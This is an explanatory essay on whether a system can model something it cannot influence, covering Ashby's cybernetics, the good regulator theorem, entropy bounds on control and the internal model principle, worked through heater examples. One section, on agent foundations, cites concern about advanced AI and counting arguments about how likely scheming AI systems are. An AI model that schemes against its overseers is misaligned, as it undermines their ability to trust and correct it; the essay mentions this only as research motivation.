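# One-way causal influence, internal models and feedback accounts of agency

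## What one-way influence, feedback and modelling mean

Plant cells have a daily clock, a cycle of chemical reactions that takes about 24 hours. Sunlight sets the clock, but the clock does not affect the sun. The claim that the clock models the sun is still partly right, because anyone who could read the chemistry could work out roughly where the sun was, even at midnight. The question is whether one-way influence is enough for modelling, or whether a system can only model what it can also affect.

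Whether a clock models the sun matters to several fields. Control engineers have proved theorems about what a regulator must contain, and some of those theorems concern disturbances that no regulator could alter. Philosophers and biologists argue over when an organism's state represents something outside it. Some theories hold that being an agent, or having a goal, consists in a certain kind of feedback with the world. There is no feedback between the clock and the sun, so if the clock still models the sun, either a system can model something without counting as an agent under these theories, or the theories are incomplete.

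In this example, the sun is the source, the system whose state another system may or may not model. The clock is the controller, the system that supposedly does the modelling. The term "controller" comes from engineering, and it is convenient to keep it even for systems that control nothing.

### Four wirings

The source may or may not affect the controller, and the controller may or may not affect the source. That gives four cases.

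| Influence | Ashby's description | Example (source, controller) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two independent parts | The weather in Lima, a kettle in Leeds |
| Source to controller only | The source dominates the controller | The sun, a plant's daily clock |
| Controller to source only | The controller dominates the source | A lamp, the timer that switches it |
| Both | Feedback | The air in a room, its thermostat |

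The descriptions come from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1956 he illustrated the difference between one-way influence and feedback with rules for two numbers, x and y, where a prime marks the value at the next step. Under the rules x′ = 2xy and y′ = x − y², each number affects the other's next value, so the action is circular. If the first rule is changed to x′ = 2x, x still affects y, but y no longer affects x. In Ashby's terms, x then dominates y.

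He also gave a test to find out how two real systems are connected. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, sets one system to several values in turn, and checks whether the other's next move changes. If it never does, the first system has no immediate effect on the second. This is an intervention, a change someone makes to one variable from outside to see which others respond, and it requires no knowledge of the mechanism in between.

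The test can miss an effect in two ways. First, an effect may be present only in some states. Under the rule y′ = 2uy − z, changing u changes y's next value except when y is zero. Similarly, a controller might respond to its surroundings only when something goes wrong. Second, an effect may be indirect. Ashby imagined a machine with a photocell among its inputs and a lamp among its outputs. The lamp has no effect on the photocell until someone puts up a mirror that reflects its light back, which creates a feedback loop through the room. To claim that influence runs only one way, one has to rule out such indirect paths as well as direct connections.

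Ashby treats an arrow from one part to another as a channel of communication, because variety in the first part leads to variety in the second. The channel works even if the second part has no effect on the first. One-way influence therefore carries information, and the dispute is over whether that is enough for agency.

### The source and the plant

Engineers use the term "plant" for the thing a controller is meant to keep in some desired condition. The plant is often not the source.

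Noise-cancelling headphones show the difference between one-way influence and feedback. The example comes from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), a post on information and control. The headphones pick up sound from outside and produce an inverted wave that cancels it. The source is the street noise, and the plant is the sound that reaches the ear. The headphones greatly change the sound at the ear but do not affect the traffic. Some headphones have a second microphone inside the ear cup, which measures the sound left after cancelling. This creates a feedback loop between the headphones and the sound in the ear, but the loop does not include the street.

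Whether the headphones "have feedback with their environment" is therefore two questions with different answers. Much of the literature refers to a single environment, which can make a controller seem to be in a feedback loop with the thing it is modelling when it is in a loop with something else.

### Three claims in one word

In its weakest sense, "models" means correspondence, where some mapping pairs each state of the controller with a state of the source. If their changes of state also match, so that the controller's next state corresponds to the source's next state, the controller is a structural model. Correspondence comes in degrees, which information theorists measure as mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one system's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino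 and Altair (2026) use this measure to ask how much information an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) contains about the world it is optimal for. They state that the answer implies nothing about the form an internal model would take.

Correspondence measured as mutual information is symmetric, so a clock carries as much information about the sun as the sun does about the clock. Two systems can also correspond when neither influences the other, as when a printed tide table matches the tide for months.

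Tracking also requires the correspondence to last and to return after a disturbance. If an earthquake shifts the timing of the tide, the tide table stays the same, while a float on a pole moves with the water. Tracking therefore requires a causal arrow from the source to the controller, and intervening on the source will show whether that arrow exists. It doesn't require an arrow back, so one-way influence seems to be enough for tracking in this sense.

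The third claim is that the controller's state represents the source for something that uses that state. A barometer in an empty house tracks air pressure, but nobody uses its reading. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, describes a world model that has a use within a system. The model takes in observations, and a search process can query it to find a plan. The system's goals would be stated partly in terms of the model's contents.

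For a system to use a model, the model must causally influence something else, but it is much less clear what. Influence on a search process inside the same system seems to be enough, even if the system cannot affect the source it models, such as the sun. Someone who thinks that use must show itself in results will also require influence on a plant (the system being controlled), but even that influence need not reach the source. A stricter view, on which a system represents only what it can act upon, would rule out the clock from the start, but it would also rule out an astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy, which is a serious objection.

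There is another difficulty with use. A commenter on Wentworth's post described an algorithm that draws many candidate models of the world, scores each one against the data, and adjusts its plan slightly based on each model, weighted by score. With enough repetitions, it should reach the plan that an agent with an explicit model would have found. Yet the computer's memory never holds a model that sums up what the data support. The algorithm uses information about the world, but no part of it can be identified as the world model. The commenter conceded that the algorithm would generally need more computation, and a theorem about the most efficient agents might still support Wentworth's view.

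### Feedback accounts of agency

On a feedback account of agency, a system pursues a goal when it is in a closed causal loop with the thing it steers, so that the results of its actions affect what it does next. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purpose in terms of feedback. The standard example, repeated in Wikipedia's *Cybernetics*, is a person steering a ship, who holds a course by responding to the effects of the steering. *The ECCO System*, an online account of cybernetic principles, makes the stronger claim that every instance of control depends on feedback.

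Cases of one-way influence test feedback accounts of agency because they remove the feedback loop but leave much else in place. A plant's clock, for example, follows the light without affecting it, and readjusts when the light shifts. If this looks like pursuing a goal, a defender of the feedback account has to find a loop, perhaps between the clock and the plant's own growth, or show that the appearance is misleading. If it doesn't, the case is no objection to the feedback account, but then keeping up with the world cannot be what makes something an agent.

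Feedback loops, on the other hand, are too easy to find. Engineers complained that under Ashby's definition even an ordinary pendulum would have feedback, between its position and its momentum, and they wanted to keep the word for a connection that someone had deliberately made. Ashby thought that the exact definition was nowhere important, which was reasonable for his purposes. But anyone who wants to define agency by feedback would have to specify what kind of loop counts and which two things it must connect, since nobody takes a pendulum for an agent.

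### Why agent foundations asks

Agent foundations is a small field that aims at a mathematical theory of agents, largely out of concern about what advanced AI systems might do. One of its open problems is the conjecture that "if a system has agent-like behavior, it probably has agent-like structure", in the words of *Agent structure problem*, a note on its history. Scott Garrabrant wrote a short post about it in 2019, and Wentworth's version, the agent-like structure problem, made it better known. In that version, the conjecture is that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small range of their possible states very likely contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof.

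The interest in structure is practical. A system that behaves like an agent on tested inputs may not do so on others, whereas agent-like structure would carry over. *Behavior versus structure* gives this as the reason the danger lies in structure. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, adds that people already use informal counting arguments about how likely scheming AI systems are, and that someone needs to turn those arguments into mathematics.

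They want a selection theorem, a proof that selecting systems for some behaviour also selects for some feature of their internal structure. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) laid out the programme. Wentworth later set a demanding standard for this particular problem. A proof that a system merely behaves as if it had a model does not meet it. For that reason he dismisses the good regulator theorem, Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that regulating a system requires modelling it.

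A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 is a more modest candidate. It concerns policies that lower the entropy of an environment, which is a measure in bits of how uncertain its state is:

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

Here ΔH is the reduction that a policy achieves, ΔH_blind is the most that any policy could achieve without information about the starting state X, and I(X;A) is the mutual information between that state and the action A. A policy that achieves a reduction two bits larger than any blind policy could must have at least two bits of information about its environment.

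*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates the theorem with a game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random and the player enters another. If the two match, the computer prints five zeros; otherwise it prints its own string. A player who sees none of the computer's digits can reduce the entropy of the printout from 5 bits to about 4.94. Seeing the first digit lets the player reduce it to about 4.85 bits, and seeing all five lets them reduce it to zero. If the printout ignored the player, seeing all five digits would not help them reduce its entropy, though they might have as much information as before. The theorem only supports inferences from a player's effect on the printout to their information, so it can't be used to draw conclusions about a pure observer.

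Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come nearer to a world model. Theirs is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They put either-or goals to an agent and note which branch it chooses, since a competent agent will tend to choose the branch that is likelier to succeed. Enough such choices fix the probabilities. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, the error is at most

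√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Longer sequences therefore require a more accurate model. Nothing about P can be recovered from an agent that only ever aims at the next state.

This would probably not satisfy Wentworth. The proof assumes that the agent observes its whole environment, a restriction Wentworth rules out, and it recovers the model from the agent's choices without identifying which part of the agent holds it. The assumptions about action matter more here. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent has at least two available actions and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens their requirement of competence on every goal to competence on average and explicitly assumes that actions influence what happens next.

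Nayebi then turns to environments that the agent observes only in part, where action plays a smaller role. The agent still carries out prescribed sequences of actions, but it expresses its predictions as bets through a "report bit", an output that has no effect on the environment. An agent that bets well must predict well, and to do that it needs a memory that distinguishes histories with clearly different futures.

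Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle of control theory for linear systems in 1976, and Wonham gave an abstract version the same year. In the abstract version, the controller and its environment change together under one fixed rule and never leave a set of desired states. Within that set, the controller is autonomous, meaning its next state depends only on its own present state. If differences in the whole system also eventually show up in the controller's states, each controller state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, so one could follow the environment by watching the controller alone. Wonham takes this to mean that the controller contains a model of the outside world.

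The conditions do not require the controller to do anything. The joint rule may include influence in both directions, in one, or in neither. So the theorem, which engineers proved about regulators, also applies to systems that don't regulate anything, and it shows only that they have correspondence, the weakest sense of "models". Using it to infer a world model from agent-like behaviour requires an added premise about action and a decision about what the action must affect.

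## A heating controller that reads only the weather

Suppose that a heater has a thermometer on the outside wall of a house and none indoors. It measures the outdoor temperature S and sets an amount of heat R, and together S and R fix the room temperature Z. The arrows of influence are:

S → R, S → Z, R → Z

Nothing points back at S, the weather, so its influence is one-way. The plant is the room. The best-known theorem on control and modelling, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), uses this causal structure. They concluded from the theorem that the brain, as a regulator of its owner's survival, must model its environment. Their examples include an airport control tower and a hunter shooting at a pheasant, but the heater is easier to calculate with.

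### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy is zero if Z always takes the same value, and it rises as the outcomes spread out. Unlike the average size of an error, it works for outcomes that people can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl. But it doesn't depend on which value Z takes, so a heater that keeps a room at exactly 5 °C all winter gets a perfect score.

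The proof treats a regulator as a table of probabilities, p(R|S), the chance of each heat setting R in each kind of weather S. It assumes that each kind of weather has a fixed frequency, and that S and R determine Z exactly.

1. Suppose that a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy, but that in some weather it sometimes picks one setting and sometimes another, and that these lead to different room temperatures.
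2. Shift a little probability from one setting to the other, so that the more common of the two temperatures becomes more common still. If they are equally common, either direction will do.
3. Making two probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, for instance, and a 60–40 split has 0.97. The original regulator therefore didn't have the lowest possible entropy, which contradicts step 1.
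4. So an optimal regulator produces only one room temperature in each kind of weather. If several settings would produce it, keep one and drop the rest. This leaves Z unchanged, and R is now a function of S, R = h(S).

In the theorem, "model" means only the function h. Conant and Ashby accept that a regulator can be optimal without being a model in this sense, but they regard any such regulator as unnecessarily complex.

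This is a very weak sense of "model". The proof gives the regulator S, so the regulator has nothing to work out about the weather, and the theorem only shows that it gains nothing by adding randomness. The function h can also be a constant. If one heater setting brings the room to the same temperature in any weather, a heater that stays at that setting is an optimal regulator. R is then a function of S but carries no information about the weather. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a later post that extends the proof, acknowledges that an optimal regulator may respond to every input in the same way. So the theorem doesn't even guarantee a correspondence between the regulator and the source.

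### Three kinds of weather

Let S be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, for a cold, ordinary or warm day. R is the heat supplied minus the usual amount, and Z = S + R is the room's temperature minus the desired temperature.

If R is constant, Z takes three equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. A heater that sets R to 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the weather, does worse, at 1.918 bits, because its randomness adds to the weather's. If R = −S, then Z is always zero and has no entropy. The rule R = 5 − S does equally well by this measure, although the room is always five degrees too hot.

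In this example, the controller can succeed only if its heat settings correspond to the weather. Getting the same Z in three kinds of weather requires three different heat settings, so anyone who sees the setting can tell what the weather is. But this follows from how this particular room responds to heat, not from the theorem alone.

### Reading the weather and reading the room

The heater uses feedforward control, which means it acts on a measured disturbance (the weather) without measuring the result (the indoor temperature). Feedback control measures the result. The two handle different problems. For example, feedback can correct for an unexpected heat leak, which this heater cannot detect.

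Suppose someone leaves a window slightly open and the room loses a constant amount of heat L, so that Z = S + R − L. The weather-reading heater still sets R = −S, so the room is too cold by L every day, and the heater can't detect this. The entropy of Z is zero despite the error, because the error is the same each day. The entropy would be positive only for someone who didn't know the size of the leak. If L were equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, that person would have 2 bits of uncertainty about Z.

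Now take a heater with only an indoor thermometer, which corrects its setting each day by the previous day's error:

R(t+1) = R(t) − Z(t)

Substituting for Z(t) gives R(t+1) = L − S(t), so Z(t+1) = S(t+1) − S(t). After one day the leak cancels out, although nobody measured it, and the result is the change in the weather since the day before. If each day's weather is independent of the last, this change has an entropy of 2.197 bits, which is more than if the heater had never adjusted.

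A heater with both thermometers can cancel the weather's effect directly and use the indoor error to correct for the leak. After the first day, the four possibilities compare as follows.

| What the heater reads | Average error | Entropy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (R = 0) | −L | 1.585 bits |
| The weather | −L | 0 |
| The room | 0 | 2.197 bits |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Weather that is independent from one day to the next is a hard test for feedback. An ordinary thermostat, though, leaves only a small error because it responds within minutes, before the weather changes much.

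Conant and Ashby preferred feedforward to control by error, which they described as primitive and inferior. An error has to occur before the regulator can respond, so the entropy can never reach zero. Their example is a cow, whose brain contains a centre that increases heat production when the blood cools. If an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the brain's temperature rises without falling first, because the nervous system has already sensed the cold at the skin. The reflex that responds to error acts only as a reserve. This argument works for disturbances that the animal can sense in advance, but it would still need the reserve for others, as the leak shows.

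The heater that reads only the room also makes it harder to say what a controller models. Its setting, L − S(t), carries information about yesterday's weather, though the heater has no outdoor thermometer. But the setting doesn't distinguish the weather from the leak, since a cold day and a wide-open window can require the same heat. The feedback loop connects the heater to the room and doesn't include the weather.

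### Does the theorem cover a thermostat?

One online explanation of the theorem used a thermostat as its standard example, with S as the outdoor temperature. Richard Kennaway objected that an ordinary thermostat measures Z, the indoor temperature, rather than S, and compares Z with the temperature someone has set. There is no arrow from S to R, so the theorem doesn't apply. Kennaway said the same of every control system that senses the variable it controls.

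The explanation's author replied that the diagram shows a single moment, and that a loop can be unrolled in time. The room temperature at one moment affects the heat setting at the next, which affects the room temperature after that, so a chain of such diagrams can represent the loop without circular arrows. Kennaway answered that the unrolled chain still has no arrow from S to R, since it runs from S₁ to Z₁ to R₂ to Z₂. He added that thermostats work in continuous time, and that people can reason about an endless chain only because the same piece keeps repeating, so they are still analysing the loop.

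Another participant thought time steps were harmless because heat takes a while to reach the sensor. He also pointed out that the theorem concerns the best possible controller, whereas the standard designs Kennaway had in mind are often only good enough.

A single link of the chain does fit the theorem if the labels change. Let S be the room's present temperature and Z its next temperature. The thermostat, R, reads S, and both affect Z. The theorem then implies that the best thermostat of the simplest kind sets its heat as a function of the room's present temperature. But the thermostat now "models" the room, which it does affect, and the weather has become noise. The original proof doesn't allow noise in Z, although *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes that restriction. Unrolling therefore preserves some of the mathematics, but it gives no reason to say that the thermostat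 models the weather, and Kennaway is right on that point.

Conant and Ashby thought they had dealt with feedback. In their version of control by error, the regulator receives information about the disturbance only after the disturbance has passed through the system S. This differs from a thermostat, which reads the outcome rather than S. The generalised theorem met similar complaints and a request for a practical example. The reply was that it is a toy model, of interest for the theory of optimisation and not for building thermostats.

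### How limited memory can force a model

Wentworth did not accept the original theorem as evidence of internal structure, but he tried to repair it. He first replaced the regulator's input S with data X, such as a barometer reading, which may only partly predict S. He also replaced low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The best regulator without needless variation then chooses its action according to the probability of each value of S given X. If two barometer readings imply the same chance of frost, the regulator takes the same action for both.

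*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result for entropy, which is harder because the choices for different readings interact. A heater might keep the room at exactly 18 °C after one reading and exactly 21 °C after another. The room's temperature then has zero entropy given either reading, but up to 1 bit when both are considered together. In both versions of the result, the regulator only has to behave as if it had calculated the probabilities, so a lookup table from readings to heat settings would do equally well.

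Wentworth's stronger result adds a memory and a delay. The regulator receives X, stores some information M, and later receives a second input Y that determines its task. It must then choose R using only M and Y. Suppose a heater reads its barometer in the evening and must decide in the morning whether to run. Let p be the probability of frost given the reading. If a frozen pipe costs 1 and running the heater costs c, the heater should run whenever p is greater than c. The second input is the price c, which the heater doesn't have in the evening.

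Two evening readings that imply frost probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 lead to different decisions if the price turns out to be 0.5, so the memory must distinguish them. If enough prices are possible, some price will separate any two probabilities, so the memory must preserve p itself. But two readings that imply the same p lead to the same decision at every price, so a memory that holds as little as possible will not distinguish them. M then matches p one to one, however the heater encodes it. In the general theorem, M must likewise be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for S given X.

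All the conditions matter. If the price were always 0.5, the heater would need to store only one bit, whether to run or not. With unlimited memory, it could store the raw barometer reading and work out p in the morning. The theorem also assumes optimal decisions, and real systems fall short of that. But unlike the 1970 theorem, it identifies something inside the regulator that deserves to be called a model.

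The repaired theorem requires the regulator to influence the outcome, but not the source. The heater can't prevent a frost, yet it must store the probability of one. If running the heater made no difference to the pipes, the best policy would need no memory of the barometer.

### What a measured bit can add

Touchette and Lloyd's bound on entropy reduction also applies to the heater. They first proved it in a 2000 letter, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, and returned to it in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Under this bound, each measured bit can add at most one bit to the entropy reduction that the best action could achieve without measurement.

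Learning the action A reduces the uncertainty about the starting state X by I(X;A) on average. For any given action, the controller acts like a blind one starting from the remaining uncertainty, so it can remove at most ΔH_blind more. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so the total reduction can't exceed I(X;A) + ΔH_blind.

In the example with three kinds of weather, the heater can only shift the temperature up or down, which doesn't reduce entropy by itself, so ΔH_blind is zero. The rule R = −S uses 1.585 bits of information and removes 1.585 bits of entropy, exactly as much as the bound allows. A sensor that only distinguishes cold days from the rest provides 0.918 bits. The heater's best rule is then to add one unit of heat on cold days, which leaves the room too warm on warm days and removes only 0.667 bits of entropy,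 less than the 0.918 bits the bound allows.

By contrast, the bound requires no information when an action chosen without measurement can remove all the entropy, as when one setting brings the room to the same temperature in any weather. This setting is the constant regulator that Conant and Ashby's theorem also counts as a model. In chaotic systems, at the other extreme, every available action can increase the uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd calculate how much information a controller must gather at each step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

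Touchette and Lloyd call their measuring controller "closed-loop", but it reads the starting state and not the result of its action. Its diagram is the same as the weather-reading heater's, so the bound holds with or without feedback in the sense of a closed causal loop. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) likewise states the bound for a single action. If actions repeat and each final state becomes the next starting state, as with a room, the measuring controller affects what it will measure next, whereas the weather-reading heater does not affect tomorrow's weather.

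### Ruffini's algorithmic version

In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) treats the world W and the regulator R as two computer programs that influence each other by exchanging signals for a fixed number of steps, and he records an output x. A good regulator makes x simpler than it would be with the regulator switched off. Ruffini measures simplicity by K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, and Δ is the amount by which the regulator reduces K(x).

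His definition of a model is shared information between the two programs:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

This is the number of bits saved by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately. Ruffini then asks which pairs of programs could have produced the output, giving shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any particular pair, he proves that

P((W,R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

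where C is a constant. A pair that shares little information becomes exponentially less probable as the improvement grows. The proof doesn't require linear equations or random variables, and it holds for regulators with or without feedback. K itself is impossible to compute, so Ruffini suggests estimating the improvement with ordinary file-compression software.

He concludes that a regulator that greatly simplifies the output very probably carries information about the world. That doesn't seem to follow from a bound on one pair at a time. A machine might print a long random pattern unless someone holds down a switch, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that holds down the switch greatly simplifies the output but contains no information about the pattern. Any one such machine has a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ), but there are roughly 2^Δ possible patterns, each with its own machine,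 so the machines as a group need not be improbable. The regulator that holds down the switch is another case of a constant action that works whatever the source does.

Even when the regulator shares information with the world, the theorem doesn't show what that information is about. In Ruffini's thermostat example, W includes the building and the heater as well as the outdoor temperature, the sunshine and the heat from the occupants. A thermostat could share information with W because its design suits the building, even if nothing in it corresponds to the weather. Ruffini contrasts this with the internal model principle, which treats the source of the disturbance as a separate system that the controller cannot affect.

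## A disturbance that the controller cannot reach

The internal model principle is a family of theorems about controllers that cancel a disturbance completely. The source of the disturbance, called the exosystem, is assumed to run independently of the controller and the plant, so its influence is one-way. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, compares the exosystem to an orchestra and everything else to an attentive but passive audience.

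The arrows run differently from those of the weather-reading heater:

source → plant ⇄ controller

The controller measures only the plant, so whatever reaches it from the source comes through the plant. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, write this as three rules for the next states of the environment E, the plant P and the controller C:

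E′ = f(E)  P′ = g(P, E, C)  C′ = h(C, P)

The plant and the controller each appear in the other's rule, so they form a feedback loop. Neither appears in the rule for the environment. The same theory covers a controller that follows an outside signal instead of cancelling one, such as a motor that keeps a telescope pointed at a star.

### A constant disturbance

Let x be a room's temperature minus the desired temperature, u the heat that the controller supplies (negative for cooling) and d the heat that comes in from outside. The temperature changes at the rate

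x′ = −x + u + d

where the prime now marks a rate of change and −x is the room's own tendency to lose excess heat. Let d = 2 throughout. Without a controller, the room settles 2 degrees too warm.

The simplest feedback cools the room in proportion to the error. With u = −4x, the equation becomes x′ = −5x + 2, and the room settles at x = 0.4. Some error must remain because at x = 0 the controller would supply no cooling while heat still came in from outside. A stronger response shrinks the error, to 0.04 with u = −49x, but never removes it. Engineers knew this by the 1930s, and Wonham describes high gain, or a strong response, as a drawback of relying on error feedback alone.

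Now let the controller also keep a running total of the error. Call the total z, so that z′ = x, and set

u = −4x − 5z.

The total, z, stops changing only when x = 0, and x stays at zero only if −5z + 2 = 0. So z settles at 0.4, and the integral term, −5z, settles at −2, the negative of the disturbance. If the room starts at the right temperature with z = 0, it warms by at most about 0.3 degrees before the error dies away.

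This is integral control, which most industrial controllers use. The heater with only an indoor thermometer used it too, which is why it could cancel a leak it never measured.

The running total z counts as an internal model because, when the error is zero, it obeys z′ = 0, just as the disturbance obeys d′ = 0. The designer builds in this law but not the value 2, which the controller reaches through feedback. The controller tracks the disturbance but does not affect it. If the outside heat rises to 3, the integral term moves to −3. If someone resets z to zero, the room warms for a while and z climbs back to 0.4, but d stays at 2 throughout.

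As with the noise-cancelling headphones, the source of the disturbance is outside the controller's feedback loop. The integral term still models the disturbance and cancels its effect exactly, so a system can model something it cannot affect.

It is less clear that the integral term is only about the disturbance. If the cooler works at half strength, so that x′ = −x + 0.5u + d, the term settles at −4, though the outside heat is still 2. The term corresponds to the control needed to offset the heat, so working out d from it requires knowing the plant as well. Baltieri and colleagues quote an early remark of Wonham's that the environment is a "convenient fiction", a way for a designer to specify which disturbances the controller must cancel. On that reading, the controller models a class of signals, regardless of what produces them.

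### A disturbance that oscillates

Suppose the outside heat rises and falls as d = 2 sin t. With the integral controller, the temperature keeps swinging by about 0.31 degrees either side of the target, hardly better than the 0.39 degrees with u = −4x alone. The controller's running total can settle at a constant value, but a constant can't cancel a disturbance that keeps rising and falling.

The controller needs a part that can oscillate by itself. Let it keep two quantities, p and q, with

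p′ = q  q′ = −p + x  u = −4x − 5q.

When x = 0, these are the equations of a frictionless pendulum making small swings, so p and q follow sine waves indefinitely. A source that produces sin t obeys the same two equations without the x. Once the room has settled, q equals 0.4 sin t, so the term −5q equals −2 sin t, which is again the negative of the disturbance.

The table gives the error that remains in the long run. For the wave, this is the temperature's largest deviation from the target.

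| Controller | Constant heat, d = 2 | Oscillating heat, d = 2 sin t |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.41 |
| Proportional (u = −4x) | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Proportional and integral | 0 | 0.31 |
| Proportional and oscillator | 0.4 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Each part removes only the kind of disturbance that it can generate. Ruffini notes that a controller regulating several quantities needs a copy of the generator for each. Random weather, independent from one day to the next, has no generator to copy, so the heater with the indoor thermometer could remove the effect of the leak but not that of the weather.

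The oscillator is a more convincing model than the integrator, since anything constant obeys z′ = 0, whereas few things oscillate at a given frequency. It is also easier to get wrong, because feedback sets the height and timing of its wave but the designer has to supply the frequency. If the outside heat oscillates at a frequency of 1.1 instead of 1, regulation is no longer perfect and the temperature swings by about 0.08 degrees, a fifth of what it would without the oscillator.

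Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, regard this as the main obstacle to using the principle more widely. They argue that requiring an exact copy of the exosystem is unrealistic in practice, and that the environment may vary so much that there is no true frequency to copy. Integral control avoids the problem because its law has no parameter to calibrate. A designer can also let the controller adjust its own frequency as it runs, but Sepulchre and colleagues read the history of adaptive control as evidence that this makes controllers less robust.

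### Why the generator has to be there

The examples show that an integrator or an oscillator is enough, and the internal model principle is the stronger claim that one is necessary. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag gives a short argument for this claim for linear systems, including those not divided into plant and controller.

Engineers write s for the operation of taking a rate of change and 1/s for taking a running total. In this notation, the room with its integral controller responds to the disturbance as

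x = s / (s² + 5s + 5) · d.

The factor s in the numerator turns any constant into zero, so a constant disturbance has no lasting effect. For the wave sin t, the numerator must contain the factor s² + 1, because sin t plus its second derivative is zero. In general, the response is p/q, where p and q are now polynomials in s. If the error always dies away, p must contain a factor that turns the disturbance into zero.

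The next step is to divide q by p, which gives q = ap + b, where b is the remainder. With that substitution, x = (p/q)d becomes

x = (1/a) · (d − (b/p)x).

This describes a feedback loop in which the system subtracts (b/p)x from the disturbance. For the integral controller, s² + 5s + 5 = (s + 5)s + 5, so b/p is 5/s, and the system subtracts five times the running total of x. For the oscillating controller, b/p is 5s/(s² + 1), which is the oscillator. The polynomial that cancels the disturbance is also the denominator in the feedback path, where it generates that same disturbance.

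The argument fails if p is zero, meaning the disturbance never shows up in the output. This happens with the weather-reading heater, which measures d directly and sets u = −d. The temperature never moves, yet nothing in the heater could generate a constant signal by itself. Every version of the principle therefore needs a condition that excludes this case. Francis and Wonham, in their theorem for linear systems, required regulation to stay perfect when the plant changes. The weather-reading heater fails this test, because if its cooling falls to half strength, the room ends up 1 degree too warm. The integral controller passes because it brings x to zero whether the cooling is at full or half strength.

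The robustness that Francis and Wonham require doesn't cover changes to the internal model itself. If the running total leaks slightly, with z′ = x − 0.1z, an error of about 0.04 remains.

Sontag uses a different condition, signal detection, under which the output must reflect sudden changes in the input. He chose it with biology in mind, because an organism often needs to detect a change and then return to normal, whereas a car's suspension would ideally keep anyone from noticing a bump in the road. His example is how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts to a chemical in its surroundings. In the model he uses, the output y is the difference between the activity of the cell's receptors and its usual level. The total concentration of receptors, B, obeys B′ = y, so B is an integrator, which allows the activity to return to normal after the chemical's concentration jumps.

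That model treats the chemical's concentration as an outside input. But a swimming bacterium changes the concentration it meets by moving, so the influence is one-way only if the description leaves out the bacterium's movement. Sontag's theorem concerns the response to a given signal, and it holds whether or not the organism can then change that signal.

Ruffini adds that for nonlinear systems an internal model is not always necessary, and the guarantees usually hold only near the desired behaviour. Sontag's nonlinear theorem needs two technical conditions beyond signal detection, both of which linear systems satisfy automatically.

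### The abstract theorem

*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) proves a version of the principle without differential equations, for abstract automata, which are systems that move from state to state under a fixed rule. In Wonham's 2018 restatement, the whole system consists of a source, a plant and a controller, and the target set K is the set of states in which the error is zero. The theorem has three main conditions.

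- **Regulation.** Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters a set of states A and stays there. Every state in A lies in the target set K, and each state of the source occurs in A exactly once.
- **Autonomy.** While the whole system is in K, the controller's next state depends only on the controller's present state. Wonham calls this condition error feedback, because a controller that responds only to errors has nothing to respond to when there are none.
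- **Detectability.** Any two different states in A sooner or later lead to different controller states, so an onlooker who watched only the controller could eventually tell them apart.

The conclusion is that, within A, the controller's changes of state copy those of the source, with a different controller state for each source state. Here is an outline of the proof.

1. Take any controller state and any state of the whole system in K that includes it. Let the whole system move one step and note the controller's new state. Because of autonomy, it doesn't matter which state of the whole system one picks, so this gives a rule for the controller alone.
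2. The system never leaves A, and A lies inside K, so the rule gives the controller's state at every later step.
3. Suppose that two different states in A had the same controller state. By the rule, the controller would also be in the same state one step later, and at every step after that. This contradicts detectability, so each controller state belongs to only one state in A and therefore to only one state of the source.

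A small example meets all the conditions. A traffic light cycles through red, green and amber, and a repeater lamp further up the road, which has no effect on the light, should always show the same colour. If the colours match, the lamp moves on to the next colour by itself. If they don't, it stays on its present colour until the light reaches that colour. From any starting point, the two match within two steps, and from then on the lamp's cycle copies the light's.

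The proof is short because the conditions already contain most of the conclusion. Once the controller is autonomous, detectability means that different states in A have different controller states. Wonham remarks that one could drop detectability by merging source states that never make a difference to the controller, but this weakens the conclusion. If one heater setting suits every kind of weather, merging leaves a source with a single state, and a heater fixed at that setting models it trivially.

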